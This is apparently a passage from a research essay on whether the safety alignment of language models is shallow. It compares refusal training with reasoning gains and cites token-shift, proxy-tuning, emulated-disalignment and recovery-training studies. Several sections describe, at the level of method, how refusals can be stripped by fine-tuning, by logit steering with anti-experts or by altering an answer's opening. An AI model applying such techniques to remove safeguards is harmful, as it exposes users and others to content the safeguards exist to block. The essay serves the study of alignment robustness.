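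*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* formally defines the early kind of shallowness. Alignment is shallow if the aligned model matches the training data up to some position *t*₁, and after a later position *t*₂ its distribution stays within a small distance of the base model's. The definition sets no upper limit on *t*₂, so any model meets the second condition if *t*₂ is the last token of the answer. A claim that alignment is shallow is therefore useful only if it includes a number of tokens.

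Reinforcement learning on mathematics also acts early in the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it continue. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

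They chose these openings without looking at the correct answers. They listed the 20 most likely openings, used each to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

Reinforcement learning had produced much the same shortcut, raising the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The KL divergence between the base and trained models peaked within the first two token positions. After that, the two models made largely similar predictions when given the same text. This pattern looks a lot like the curves that Qi and colleagues measured for safety alignment.

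But the base model had to learn the mathematics before two opening tokens could help it solve competition problems. Wang and colleagues traced the link between opening and skill to the model's training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for the last stage of pretraining and retrained the model. It then solved 37.2% of the problems when its answers began with "Chicken", up from 2.4%.

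An early change therefore shows where training acted, but little about how much the model knows. The practical consequences still differ, because someone attacking a safety-trained model has a reason to replace a good opening with a bad one, and a student using a mathematics model does not.

### Changing few positions

The best-known count of changed tokens comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues' *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the same text and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

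The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and second or third at another 14.5%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% "shifted". Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dog breeds, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the animal's size were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifts also shrank as the answer went on. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct gave similar results.

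At every position, the base model had the chat model's preceding text as context, including all the shifted tokens, so these figures don't mean that it could have written 77.7% of the answer alone. On its own, it might have gone wrong at the first shifted token.

A token's rank also doesn't measure its importance. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), models had to find the total cost of some pastries. A partly aligned model set out every step properly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The fully aligned model gave the correct total, $694, which differs by only one digit but takes arithmetic to get right.

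Training that improves reasoning also tends to shift few tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories to models trained on worked solutions and found 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the figures for Llama-2-Chat. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer positions. *Sparse but Critical* measured its effect on answers to AIME 2024 using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, and found the distribution almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. If the share of unchanged tokens measured superficiality, learning to solve competition problems would be more superficial than alignment.

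Those few positions strongly affect accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* found that inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually raised accuracy towards the trained model's. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports a similar recovery. In Qwen3-0.6B, about 8% of tokens showed marked disagreement with the base model, and many of these concerned what to do next.

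Fei and colleagues tested nudging on Gemma-2 models with a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words. Working alone, the 27B base model solved 6.7% of the puzzles and its 2B guide solved 4.7%. Together they solved 86%, while the large aligned model solved 82%.

### Moving between models

The effects of training unrelated to safety also carry over from small models to large ones. When Liu and colleagues used guides trained on trivia or school mathematics, proxy-tuning closed an average of 87% of the gap to a directly trained 70B model, about the same as the 88% for general chat training.

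Long chains of reasoning transfer less completely. Zhang and colleagues used a small reasoning guide to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which closed 45% of the gap between that model and a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. On AIME 2025 the steered model scored 19.2%, hardly better than the small guide's 18.8%, but on PhD-level science questions it scored 41.8%, well above both the guide's 28.9% and the large model's 36.9%.

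They also tried guides trained by reinforcement learning, including one trained on a single problem. That guide raised the large model's AIME 2024 score from 14.6% to 17.5%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the gain is about seven more correct answers out of 240, which is weak evidence at best that the guide's training transfers to the large model.

The guide seems to contribute more than a tendency to write at length. When Zhang and colleagues made the large model continue by inserting "Wait" wherever it would have stopped, it mostly repeated itself. By contrast, "Okay" worked in Olmo. A word probably works only if training has already tied it to the right behaviour and it comes at a point where the model can still change course.

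Refusals seem to transfer more completely than mathematics, but they are also easier to transfer. A stock phrase is a good answer to a plain harmful request, while every mathematics problem needs its own solution, so a small guide can reach the maximum score on refusals but not on mathematics. The difference reflects how simple the behaviour is, at least as these benchmarks measure it, as much as how deeply the large model learned it.

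### Undoing the change

Part of the reversibility is plain algebra, since swapping the expert and anti-expert undoes any steering, whether it was for refusals, tone or arithmetic.

Reasoning gains are easy to undo too. *Sparse but Critical* also reversed its experiment by putting a small number of the base model's token choices into answers otherwise written by the trained model. Accuracy fell to the base model's level. This may be unsurprising, since one wrong step can ruin a solution, but it means that a change can be valuable and hard to learn yet still easy to undo.

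If refusals are superficial because they are easy to remove, then their loss is also superficial, because refusals can be just as easy to restore. Chen and colleagues took a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that, after further fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 96% of AdvBench requests. They applied a correction to its logits that they had learned earlier by comparing the original chat model with its base version. The rate of harmful answers fell to 8%, and the MMLU score fell by only one point, from 46.6% to 45.6%.

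### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this discussion draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind emulated disalignment) proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

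"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that alignment is shallow by fine-tuning a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

LIMA was weak on safety. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including just 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When Chen and colleagues later applied the LIMA recipe to Llama-2-7B, the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 66% to 84%. Evidently, a model that learns the format of a helpful assistant without enough refusals can become more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt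 with three worked examples in the style of a careful assistant, which cut the rate to 7% without any training.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) makes the main case against the view that alignment is shallow. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising as a power of the number of examples. Fine-tuned models could also learn and use facts from after their pretraining cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar division in OLMo-2-1B, where a little supervised training taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

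The strongest recent defence changes the definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score δ on a task *T*, if it can use a model's parameters θ:

$$C(T_\delta\,|\,\theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The hypothesis then says that a pretrained model makes this program length small for many hard tasks. A program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, so all three kinds of evidence can be measured on the same scale. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, while the unadapted models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

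This answers part of the criticism, because accuracy that keeps rising with more data just means that higher scores need longer programs. SmolLM3's pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, but after post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. However, nobody can compute the true minimum program length, so every figure is an upper bound, and none of the tasks in the main experiments involved safety.

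Still, the measure is useful for judging guidance. A 7B expert stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 10¹¹ bits, so its success as a guide is poor evidence that the behaviour it adds is superficial. The refusal sentence that Chawla and colleagues tried is far better evidence for the hypothesis, because it is only 41 characters (328 bits) long and worked at least as well as their guide on plain harmful requests. But a program that refuses everything is also very short, so the score has to include harmless requests that the model should answer.

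"Superficial" in this sense also differs from "shallow". Recovery training needed only 256 safety examples to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse in the middle of a harmful answer, so a small amount of added information can affect text far into an answer. Conversely, teaching a model the name of a new prime minister changes only one or two words, but reformatting could not have supplied the name.

### Outputs and internal representations

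All of these tests measure what a model writes. Guidance changes only the choice of the next token. It doesn't change the large model's parameters, so for a given text the model's internal activations are the same with or without a guide. A successful attack can't show that safety training left those activations as they were in the base model, because the attack doesn't measure them.

Chen and colleagues did look at where in the network a change has to occur. They froze everything in a base model except the final layer, which turns the last internal state into logits, and trained that layer to imitate the aligned model. These are the results, in per cent:

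| Model | GSM8K accuracy | AdvBench, harmful answers | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
| Llama-2-7B, new final layer | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6 | 80 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B, new final layer | 22.6 | 0 | 55 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4 | 0 | 71 |

The new layer fully reproduced the refusals but only part of the mathematics. It also removed almost all of the KL divergence from the aligned model over roughly the first ten tokens, and less later. This is the best evidence that safety differs from mathematics in kind, at least for plain requests like those the layer was trained on. The table doesn't include jailbreaks or prefilling, so we can't tell from it whether the chat model's safety has parts that the new layer lacks.

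Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to treat only changes to the final layer as superficial. On Olmo3-7B, training that layer alone gave neither a short program nor a high GSM8K score. The final layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters, so a change confined to that layer isn't necessarily small.

A model can also have the knowledge it needs to refuse and still not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found with SafeProbing that jailbroken models can represent harm internally without refusing, and Cao and colleagues found the same with probes in fine-tuned models. Neither result proves that safety training reached deep into the network, since a base model can learn from ordinary text what people consider illegal.

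### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would apply the same guidance to two versions of one model, one with ordinary refusal training and one with recovery training as well. Without guidance, both versions should refuse harmful requests at the same rate, refuse harmless requests at the same low rate, and score the same on unrelated tasks. Otherwise, differences in general ability or caution might explain the results.

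Refusing mathematics, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, would make a good stand-in for refusing dangerous requests. Researchers could score answers against known solutions, without a judge deciding what counts as harmful, and nobody would have to produce dangerous text.

The experiment needs two small anti-experts, one trained like each target, and should test both on both targets. An anti-expert with ordinary refusal training resembles the ordinary target more closely, so it might fail on the other target just because it predicts that model badly. The same guidance weight can also change the two targets' outputs by different amounts, because the effect depends on each target's own probabilities. The researchers should therefore also report the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions, summed over the answer.

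They would then vary how long the steering lasts. If ordinary training is shallow, steering only the opening should get the ordinary model to give most of the answers, and steering for longer should add little. The model with recovery training should go back to refusing when the steering stops. If steering works on both models only when it continues to the end, guidance succeeds by overpowering the target, and its success is not evidence that alignment is shallow.

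The closest result so far is from Rachidy and colleagues, whose attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded over 90% of the time before recovery training and still more than half the time after it. However, that attack uses no small models, and a guide that also favours particular harmful content might narrow the difference.
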